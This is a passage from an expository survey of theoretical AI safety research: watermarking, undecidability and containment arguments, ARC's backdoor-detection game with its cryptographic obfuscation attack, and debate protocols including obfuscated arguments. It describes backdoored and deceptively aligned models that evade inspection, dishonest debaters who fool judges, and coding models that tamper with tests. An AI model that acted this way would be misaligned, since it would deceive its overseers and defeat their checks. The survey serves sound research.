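Aaronson had gone to OpenAI to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety (Filan, 2023), but his main project there was more practical. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (Aaronson, 2022) describes a way to watermark text from a language model so that the model's owner can later recognise it. In a simple case, two words are equally likely to come next. A secret function of the preceding words gives each candidate a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the model picks the word with the higher number. A reader sees nothing unusual, because each word was equally likely to be picked. But the numbers for the chosen words average two-thirds, while those for words written by someone without the secret would average one-half, so the owner can tell the difference over a long passage. Paraphrasing the text can remove the watermark.

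Aaronson's watermarking scheme was a good use of a complexity theorist's skills, because it relied on a standard cryptographic tool and people could test it immediately. It was meant to detect misuse such as plagiarism and propaganda, and did not address the deceptive AI that worried MIRI and ARC. In May 2023, near the end of his planned year at OpenAI, Aaronson called it "an extremely exciting time" for the field. Most of the projects he listed as promising were still experimental, apart from watermarking and "neurocryptography", which included the study of backdoors hidden in neural networks.

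### Barak after 2022

Barak later joined OpenAI too, where he is on the alignment team, according to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Boaz Barak*. He was still independent of MIRI and ARC, but he now worked for a company that built the systems in question. He published his next major statement, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on his blog Windows on Theory. In it he gave his own opinions and thanked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for comments.

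In 2022 Barak and Edelman expected AI to overtake people in many creative and technical fields "over the next few decades", but in January 2025 Barak expected AI with roughly human-level technical abilities within two to four years. He assumed that it would largely be a scaled-up version of existing models, so he doubted any safety method that showed no signs of working on those models. This is a stronger form of Aaronson's argument about evidence, and it applies directly to agendas built on idealised agents.

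He had also moved from prevention towards detection. The 2022 essay had in effect recommended stronger locks, but he now quoted a former colleague's remark that burglars stay away because of the alarm. He wanted AIs to follow detailed specifications and fill any gaps as a reasonable person would, instead of working out what is best for humanity. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to make them do this reliably when an attacker controls part of their input. He considered interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment.

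Barak now made the old argument about two competing firms in a new form, saying that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence if aligned ones had more computing power. He compared the unaligned one to North Korea, which could have dominated the world of 200 years ago but is a pariah today. If there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, he wrote, "we'd be doomed". The argument therefore depends on most of the powerful AIs siding with humanity. Christiano had questioned this in 2022, when he warned that the AIs defending humanity might join the attackers. One reader of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* on LessWrong broadly agreed with all six conclusions but not with many of the arguments. This reader valued detection mainly because catching an AI scheming might change what organisations did, whereas Barak had written mostly about human misuse.

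In *State of AI safety*, Barak (2026) reported that capabilities were still improving exponentially in early 2026. Models could now monitor other models, much as he and Edelman had hoped, but they remained vulnerable to deliberate attacks. He also thought society was not ready for AI.

### The 2022 premises and the agents of 2026

During the LessWrong exchange, one reader asked Barak whether he was predicting that AIs would still be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods in, say, 2026, and offered to discuss a bet. Barak made a narrower prediction, that an AI working independently for a long time would do so through small steps that people could understand. He compared it to a self-driving car, which might cross America by getting from one point to the next. He said the car's developers would not simply send it out repeatedly and reward it whenever it reached Los Angeles.

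Redwood Research estimated in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that public models in March 2026, with the right supporting software, could succeed about half the time on some programming tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. One example was a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself. The estimate covers only tasks whose results are easy to check, and Redwood thought the models could manage only much shorter tasks at 90% reliability.

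By Barak and Edelman's definitions, writing a compiler is a short-term goal, however long it takes, because someone can test the finished program. So the compiler does not refute them, and their expectation that AI would do best where people can grade the product has proved largely correct. Their account of training has proved less accurate. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on whole programming tasks and reward a model only if the finished code passes its tests. Late rewards have been less of an obstacle than the formula suggests, because a model already trained on a vast amount of text succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. Christiano had predicted in 2022 that developers could quickly adapt such models to longer-term goals.

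Coding models trained this way sometimes tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program, which is the first step in Christiano's story about the software company. This tampering does not establish his next step, in which correcting the model gives it a long-term goal. A compiler also provides little evidence about the claim that intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy. Testing that claim would require comparing AI-run firms with firms run by people and their AI advisers over several years. Even then, observers might disagree about who had done well, as Barak and Edelman pointed out about human executives.

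## Impossibility theorems from computability and cryptography

Barak and Aaronson debated what future AI would probably be like. Other researchers have tried to prove that some ways of making AI safe must fail no matter what future AI is like. Some of their theorems come from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer can answer given unlimited time. Others come from cryptography and concern what a computer can find out in a reasonable time. ARC developed new theory in response to a theorem from cryptography, but the arguments from computability have changed alignment research much less.

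### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, rather than of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. For example, no program can tell for every program whether it will ever output the letter X.

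In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any person. They imagined a checker that could always tell whether a program would harm people. For any program *T*, one could write a new program that runs *T* in isolation and harms people if and only if *T* stops. Checking the new program would then reveal whether *T* stops, which would solve Turing's problem. Since that is impossible, the checker cannot exist.

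This proves that no single procedure can judge every program correctly, but not that every superintelligent system would be impossible to check. To reach the conclusion in their title, Alfonseca and colleagues also assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Their definition of containment is strict too, requiring a control strategy to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. Leaving the machine switched off would therefore not count as containment, even though it would harm nobody.

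In a 2016 preprint with the same title, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues had called containment impossible. By 2021 they said this only of "total containment", and added that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to an arbitrarily small positive number. The Max Planck Society's press release was less careful, with the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

In February 2021, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. They pointed out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers likewise prove properties of particular programs, and have even verified an operating system. The CSER researchers added that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

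### Checking a small language

Suppose engineers program an insulin pump in a very small language that can add, subtract and compare numbers, and can repeat a step a fixed number of times. It cannot repeat a step until some condition is met, so every program stops. The pump reads the patient's blood sugar as a whole number from 0 to 255 and must never deliver more than ten units. An inspector can run any program on all 256 readings and check the doses. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to languages in which one can write every possible program.

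If the program used the last ten readings, the inspector would have to check 256¹⁰, or 2⁸⁰, combinations. At a billion a second, this would take about 38 million years. But the engineers can make inspection easy by ending the program with an instruction that cuts any dose above ten units to ten. If only this instruction can operate the pump, the inspector needs to read nothing else. This also works in an unrestricted language, where the program might run forever without delivering any insulin but could not exceed the limit.

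Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend designing AI systems that always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, one can in principle check all 2^*L* inputs. The guarantee of halting can disappear when developers put the network in a loop, as in an agent that keeps calling a language model until it decides its task is complete. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a step counter that forces the agent to stop. They would also add a "judge", a program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one.

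Melo and colleagues acknowledge that an AI guaranteed to stop may still be misaligned and that checking it may take far too long. Writing the judge is the harder part. Engineers can easily write a ten-unit dose limit, but ten units could still be the wrong dose for a particular patient, and nobody knows how to write a complete test for harm. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists.

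### What a checker must give up

In *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026), the independent researcher Ayushi Agarwal argues that an alignment checker can have any two of three properties, but not all three. The properties are soundness (it never approves a misaligned system), completeness (it approves every aligned one) and tractability (it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size).

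An exhaustive solver can be sound and complete but may take exponential time. A faster method can certify a model's behaviour only on a limited range of inputs. A checker that approves every system is fast and never rejects an aligned one, but it is useless because it also approves every misaligned one.

For ordinary neural networks, Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP. Agarwal uses Rice's theorem for systems that can run any program, but accepts that it does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because their context and numerical precision are limited.

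Agarwal also argues, less convincingly, that the trilemma would survive even if every problem in NP were easy. Agarwal's example is a system controlled by one number, θ. It takes an input between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the input is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those numbers, so a checker that tests other inputs cannot tell them apart. But Agarwal defines the checker as receiving the system itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05 without running any tests. The argument works only against a checker that has access to outputs but not weights, whereas ARC hopes to learn more by reading the weights.

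Agarwal also trained a small network and tried to certify that its output stayed above a threshold throughout a square region of inputs. A standard fast method succeeded on boxes covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive on those covering 64% or more. The result shows the limits of that method, but an exact solver could probably have settled the question for such a small network.

### The best case for the undecidability argument

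Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection about restricted languages. They argued that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose language and information about the whole world, and that anything simple enough to verify would be too weak. CSER's suggestion that designers could keep an AI from running arbitrary programs was more plausible in 2021 than it is now, because coding agents routinely write and run their own software.

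Developers could still require a proof of safety before an agent runs any program. The agent would then refuse some safe programs because nobody could find a proof, but it would never run a harmful one, provided that the definition of harm was right. The errors that Alfonseca and colleagues consider unavoidable can therefore all be refusals of safe programs. The usefulness of such an agent depends on how many useful programs it would have to refuse, which Rice's theorem does not determine.

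Real computers also have finite memory, which makes every question about their behaviour decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer in this way would require a much larger one, which would itself need checking. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends Agarwal's trilemma to bounded systems. The extension relies on properties that are PSPACE-hard, meaning that checking them is at least as hard as solving any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The paper acknowledges that other properties may be much easier to check.

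The argument is strongest as a warning against training whatever system performs best and expecting a universal test to certify it afterwards. Melo and colleagues draw the same lesson and want developers to build in guarantees from the start. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) still uses Agarwal's theorem to argue against a general certificate of alignment, but concedes that some restricted systems may not be hard to verify.

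### From planted flaws to deceptive models

In 2022 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can find some flaws planted in machine learning models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptographic assumptions to show that filtering harmful prompts and answers can be computationally infeasible.

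A planted flaw of this kind, called a backdoor, makes a model behave differently when its input activates a secret trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares this to deceptive alignment, where the trigger is a sign that training is over. Ordinary training might produce that flaw without anyone planting it. In a talk of the same title about this work, Hilton (2024) explained that current training methods improve average behaviour well but give poor worst-case guarantees.

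The 2022 theorem suggests that inspecting a finished model may not reveal whether it is deceptive. But a monitor could watch the model run and try to recognise the trigger when it arrives, which would be enough if the monitor could then block the model's response. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, modelled this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know the allowed class of functions, each of which outputs 0 or 1.

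1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f*.
2. A referee draws a trigger *t* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees *t* and chooses a backdoored function *g*. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction *ε* of inputs drawn from the distribution.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either *f* with a new random input or *g* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers on random inputs, and must say which pair it has received.

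For example, each function might be a lock that opens for exactly one of a million codes. The attacker chooses a lock, and the referee then draws a trigger code. The code almost certainly does not open that lock, so the attacker has to supply another lock that it does open. The defender can report a backdoor whenever the code opens the lock they are given, and will be wrong only about once in a million games.

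The attacker must choose the original lock before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, they could choose an original lock that opened for the trigger and a backdoored lock that opened for some other random code. Whichever lock the defender received, the code that came with it would almost always fail to open it, so the defender could only guess whether the lock was backdoored. Letting the attacker choose the trigger would cause a similar problem, because they could find two nearly identical functions and call either one the original.

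### A defender with unlimited time

Christiano and colleagues worked out, up to a constant factor, how often a defender with unlimited computing power can win. This depends on *d*, the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. For the locks, *d* is 1, because any given code opens some locks but not others, and no lock opens for two codes. For neural networks, *d* is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

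With the best strategy, the defender loses with probability roughly proportional to *dε*, up to a maximum of one half. If *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, the defender nearly always wins. If it is larger, the attacker can concentrate on *d* inputs for which every combination of answers is allowed and change only the answer to the trigger, which makes the backdoored function as plausible as the original.

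The winning strategy adapts a voting method that Hanneke and colleagues developed to protect against corrupted training data. The defender trains a new function on a limited sample of the suspect function's answers, uses it to predict the answer for the input being checked, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor.

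Suppose *d* is 100 and the backdoored function differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender can train each new function on about 200,000 answers. Each sample has at least a four-in-five chance of containing no altered answers, and a function trained on a sample without them will be wrong on at most about one random input in 2,000. If a few thousand of these functions vote, the defender wins more than 99.8% of games.

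This looks encouraging for alignment. ARC argues that training would correct a deceptive model that misbehaved on much more than 1/*d* of its training inputs, so the remaining misbehaviour should be rare enough to detect. However, Christiano and colleagues doubted that their strategy would work on a deceptive model. The strategy works because new samples are unlikely to contain a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Training a replacement in a similar way might also produce another deceptive model.

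### An efficient defender and an obfuscated program

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders limited to polynomial time. If a class of functions can be learned efficiently, the voting strategy is efficient too. To show that the reverse can fail, they built a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, assuming that every program can consult a shared random function. In one version, each function follows a random pattern except at a single input, which its description lists separately. The defender only has to check whether the input it is given is that exception.

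No efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The attacker starts with a program that uses a secret key to give every input a random-looking answer, and obfuscates it. After seeing the trigger, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer for every other input but no usable information about the answer at the trigger. The attacker then writes a second program that uses this key, inserts the wrong answer for the trigger, and obfuscates it too.

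To prove that the attack works, Christiano and colleagues considered an intermediate program that uses the punctured key but has the right answer inserted. This program gives the same answers as the original, so obfuscation prevents an efficient defender from telling the two apart. It differs from the backdoored program only in the inserted answer, and the defender cannot work out from the punctured key which answer is right. The defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

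With the original key, the defender could compute the correct answer for the trigger and compare it with the actual output. ARC took some hope from this, because developers can observe how a model was trained, and the record of training might help them as the key would help the defender.

### Counting the questions in a decision tree

The result ARC liked best for alignment concerns decision trees. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, each question halves the chance of following a particular path, so an input reaches a particular answer *k* questions deep with probability 1/2^*k*.

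Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints and the backdoored tree can differ from the original on at most one input in a trillion. The trigger follows a path of *j* questions in the original tree and *k* in the backdoored one. Every input that follows the same two paths also gets different answers from the two trees. These inputs make up at least a fraction 1/2^(*j*+*k*) of all inputs, so *j* + *k* must be at least 40. A random input has less than a one in 1,000 chance of following a path of 20 or more questions in the original tree, so the trigger's path in the backdoored tree almost certainly has more than 20.

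The defender only needs to count the questions and report a backdoor if there are 20 or more. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it is based on how the function reached its answer. They thought this might transfer better to deceptive models than relearning, since a monitor might spot the mechanism a model uses to conclude that it is no longer in training.

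Extending the idea to formulas made of logic gates is difficult. A monitor might look for combinations of signals that rarely reach a gate, but Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this method. It differs from the original on only one input, the trigger, yet on random inputs every gate receives every combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time. Christiano and colleagues noted that rewriting Read's formula can make one part switch on almost only for the trigger. A defence might therefore have to find such a rewrite before looking for anomalies.

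### What ARC and others did next

ARC had hoped to detect anomalies in a model by noticing when it produced an answer through an unusual internal process. After the paper, ARC concluded that no method can do this efficiently in the worst case from the finished model alone. It thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce the exact construction in the proof, but that informal obfuscation was much more plausible, because people already struggle to understand trained networks.

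ARC therefore recommended looking for more mechanistic defences and giving the defender more information. It proposed new versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, or the attacker has limited computing power. In another version, the attacker may choose the trigger, but it must satisfy a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Barak, who co-wrote the 2001 paper that began the study of indistinguishability obfuscation, commented on ARC's account of the work.

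Other theorists have also changed the rules. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) makes the defender's task easier by fixing the distribution of inputs, but harder by letting the attacker choose the trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, studied how to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their defender must do this more efficiently than by training a clean model from random examples, but can query the suspect model on inputs of its choice, which makes some functions much easier to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data lack cryptographic protection if the defender can obtain representative examples of the trigger, though it concedes that an attacker can make those examples hard to find.

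Cryptographic theorems specify what each player knows and how much computing each can do, so these researchers could change one condition and ask whether the attack still worked. With Rice's theorem, their main option is to restrict the programs, which specialists in formal verification had been doing for decades before the containment paper. Melo and colleagues did use undecidability to argue for particular designs, but they described their article as a restatement of established theorems.

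The proofs also provide different kinds of hard cases. Rice's theorem implies that every checker that always gives an answer fails on some program, though perhaps one that nobody would write. In ARC's construction, the attacker picks a key at random and fools any efficient defender about half the time. ARC's theorem gives researchers a precise obstacle to test their ideas against, but it does not show that trained networks contain anything like this construction.

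It also left open the narrower question of whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which have relatively few layers of gates. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, so such a defence would have to work without relearning the function.

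## Complexity theorists and AI safety by debate

The cryptographic results limit what anyone can learn by inspecting a model. Researchers working on debate study whether people can get reliable answers from AI systems they cannot inspect if two of those systems argue with each other. Their work has used complexity theory from the start. Complexity theorists have since found an error in one of its main theorems, repaired it and become co-authors.

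### Two strong debaters and a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems, here Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which said the most true and useful things. For example, if Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska, Bob may suggest Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the express service takes two weeks, so the judge only has to decide whether Bob is right about the express service.

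The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regarded this as an empirical matter, but used complexity theory to show how much debate could achieve in principle. They replaced the person with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time. If one AI system offers an answer with a short proof, *H* can judge any question in NP. Letting a second system object takes *H* beyond NP, and each further turn may extend its reach. Alice can win a debate about question *q* if

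∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until *H* decides in her favour. Every question in PSPACE (the class that limits memory but not time) can be written this way with a polynomial number of turns, so a fast judge could decide all of them if both debaters played perfectly.

For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below a trillion and give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether one number is prime.

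This resembles a famous theorem about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. Under that theorem, a single prover is enough for the verifier to check any computation in PSPACE, but only if the verifier knows the exact rules of the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the theorem fails when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement. The theorem about debate still holds in that case, which is a reason to use two debaters.

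Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as "analogies only". They also ran a small experiment in which two systems argued about a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels to a weak image classifier. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without a debate.

### One false step in a thousand

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted. He can know this because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported the results of debates between people, who lack that power.

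The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could exploit vague language, so Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen how the debate continued. They had no remedy for dishonest debaters who built a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could find.

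Suppose an argument depends on all of its 1,000 steps being true, and exactly one is false. If neither debater knows which, the honest one can only say that each step has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A judge with time to check ten steps finds the false one 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees ten correct steps, just as in a sound argument. Siding with the debater who raises the doubt doesn't help, because a dishonest debater can raise the same doubt about a sound argument of the same length.

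A debater can construct such an "obfuscated argument" without knowing where the mistake is. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater chooses a statement *A* that nobody can settle, for instance that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Together these imply *F*, and exactly one of them is false, depending on the digit. Barnes and Christiano show how to keep splitting the assertions so that only one is ever false, which gives 1,024 assertions after ten rounds. In the physics debates, people could do something similar by choosing a claim that was probably true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong.

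Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. A fast test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factors below some number *X* and none above it. Everyone knows that one of these claims is false, but a debater who could tell which for any *X* would be able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool judges for long, because they could learn to distrust arguments of that form, whereas the physics arguments had no form that was so easy to recognise.

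The discovery refuted the hope that debate could check any conclusion supported by a human-readable argument, however long. Barnes and Christiano now called this hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers with proofs short enough for the debaters to write out and a fast checker to verify. The 2018 theorem still held, because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

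Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require too much computation. The new evidence was that people could often exploit this limitation in ordinary language. That evidence was still informal. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The refutation came from inside the programme, since Christiano had helped to invent debate.

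### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader asked why the debaters could not write out their full arguments at the start and then quote each other's weakest passages. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write out.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that an honest debater in debates of this kind needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one who takes exponentially many. Alice sets out every step, Bob points to one that does not follow, and the judge checks it. The method also works for computations that involve chance.

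The difficulty is the length of the argument. A programmer would have to explain every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach its answer by a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to produce. If the length grew as the cube of the number of steps, for instance, the human-readable version of a 10,000-step computation would have a trillion steps.

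### The prover and the estimator

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues went back to exploring only part of an argument, but gave the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true instead of having to find a false one, and Alice tries to show that his probabilities are wrong.

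Suppose everyone agrees that a drug works if at least two of three trials are sound. All three are sound, but Bob has given the drug only a 40% chance of working. A round then goes as follows.

1. Alice says that 40% is too low. (She could also have called it too high or about right.)
2. She divides the claim into three subclaims, one for each trial.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers. Here he treats the trials as independent and gives each an 80% chance of being sound.
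4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities supplies the answers used for scoring. At least two trials are sound in about 90% of draws, so on average Alice gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice chooses the trial on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken. The next round is about that trial and starts from his 80%.

Bob could have avoided this loss by giving each trial a 43% chance, which makes the chance of at least two about 40%. But Alice could then choose any trial and say that 43% is too low. If a person checks the trial at this point and finds it sound, Alice gains 0.57. Each round also counts for more than the one before, so Bob can't profit by hiding a large error behind several smaller ones.

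Alice now gains little from obfuscation. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero.

The main theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the number of levels and ρ a measure of how fragile the argument is. If Alice answers honestly, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a sufficiently stable argument, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

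Pr(Alice is right) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that one can make as small as desired by giving Bob more computing power. Alice can therefore earn the full reward only by being right almost every time. This guarantee is an average over many questions, and it assumes that Alice settles on a strategy before Bob finds his best reply.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together. In the drug example, the conclusion is wrong only if at least two of the three trials are wrong, so ρ is 3/2. If every subclaim has to be true, one error is enough to make the conclusion wrong, so ρ equals the number of subclaims.

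The theorem requires stability only in the half about an honest Alice, who may lose with a correct argument if it is fragile. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from a fragile argument. The protocol therefore does not distinguish a sound chain of 1,000 necessary steps from an obfuscated one, and gives Alice little reason to offer either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought this acceptable for scientific or legal questions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof, they suggested requiring proofs that a computer can check.

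### The cost of an honest opponent

Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The proof gives him a circuit whose size is at most a constant times

*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²,

where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round and *n* the length of the question. Each gate may consult a copy of Alice. The factor *q* · 2^(3*q*) is 128 for two subclaims but more than ten billion for ten. The error η also has to be much smaller than the reward for honesty. With ρ = 4, five levels and an error of 1% of that reward, 1/η² is about 170 billion. These figures are upper limits, and a trained system might do much better.

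It is also unclear how to find such a Bob. The proof starts with uninformative probabilities, then repeatedly finds a test by which Alice could tell them from the truth and adjusts them to pass it. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains, so a circuit of the stated size must exist. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm "cannot be run". Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produced a good enough estimator.

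### Exact questions, and who was paid to work on them

By then, Irving had moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of the proof checker Lean that a central aim was to bring more complexity theorists into the field, including people new to it.

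The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* listed many of the remaining gaps as problems. The institute thought that the exponential-time algorithm behind Bob was probably unavoidable and asked theorists to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample". It also asked whether anyone could remove a factor from the size of Bob's circuit or show that the bound was already the best possible, and whether stability could be defined better. The paper included ARC's open question of whether some natural class of functions is easy to defend against backdoors but hard to learn. Other problems were less precise, such as how to handle human judges' systematic mistakes.

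A theorist can answer the exact questions without sharing the institute's views about AI, and others can check the answer. In the ELK contest, by contrast, ARC's researchers decided whether a counterexample was good enough.

The fund began with £15 million and grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris received money to study rules and incentives for AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli received money to make training more predictable. The ELLIS Institute (2026)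 in Tübingen announced another grant, for research on whether models detect that they are being tested. None of these four projects is mainly in complexity theory.

The advisers listed by the UK AI Security Institute have more of that background. They include Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs and co-wrote the 2022 theorem on planted flaws, and Andrea Lincoln, a theoretical computer scientist at Boston University. Bengio, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research are also advisers. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

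### A corrected theorem and a lower bound

According to the July 2026 version of the prover–estimator paper, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, and fixing it required changing the definition of stability. The original definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors.

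The corrected condition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already knew. This quantity is closely related to how many places a randomised checker must look to verify an untrusted proof. In October, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) used this connection to design a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of choosing a paper that doesn't support the claim. Alice then defends that paper in the same way. If she had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, one mistake would have changed the result, and Bob could have won by showing that the argument was too fragile.

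With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate has at least a 1/4⁵ chance, or one in 1,024, of exposing a false claim. Repeating the debate several thousand times would almost certainly expose it. Checking everything would mean examining 99⁵ items, or nearly ten billion.

Bob no longer has to judge whether anything is true, so this protocol does not need the estimator that nobody knew how to build. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. In the July paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that the most they could get was a guarantee on average.

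Li and colleagues then proved that, for an argument this fragile at every level, any protocol that treats human judgements as a black box needs at least roughly ρ^*d* of them. If a checker uses far fewer, one can reverse the correct conclusion by changing human answers that it rarely queries. The need for stability therefore limits debates of this kind in general, and is not just a weakness of one proof.

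This result answers the institute's question about stability for a wide class of debates. It leaves open whether the original estimator requires an exponential-time algorithm, although the new protocol makes that less important. It also does not help with systematic human error, because the judge's answers are correct by assumption.

### Critics who joined and critics who did not

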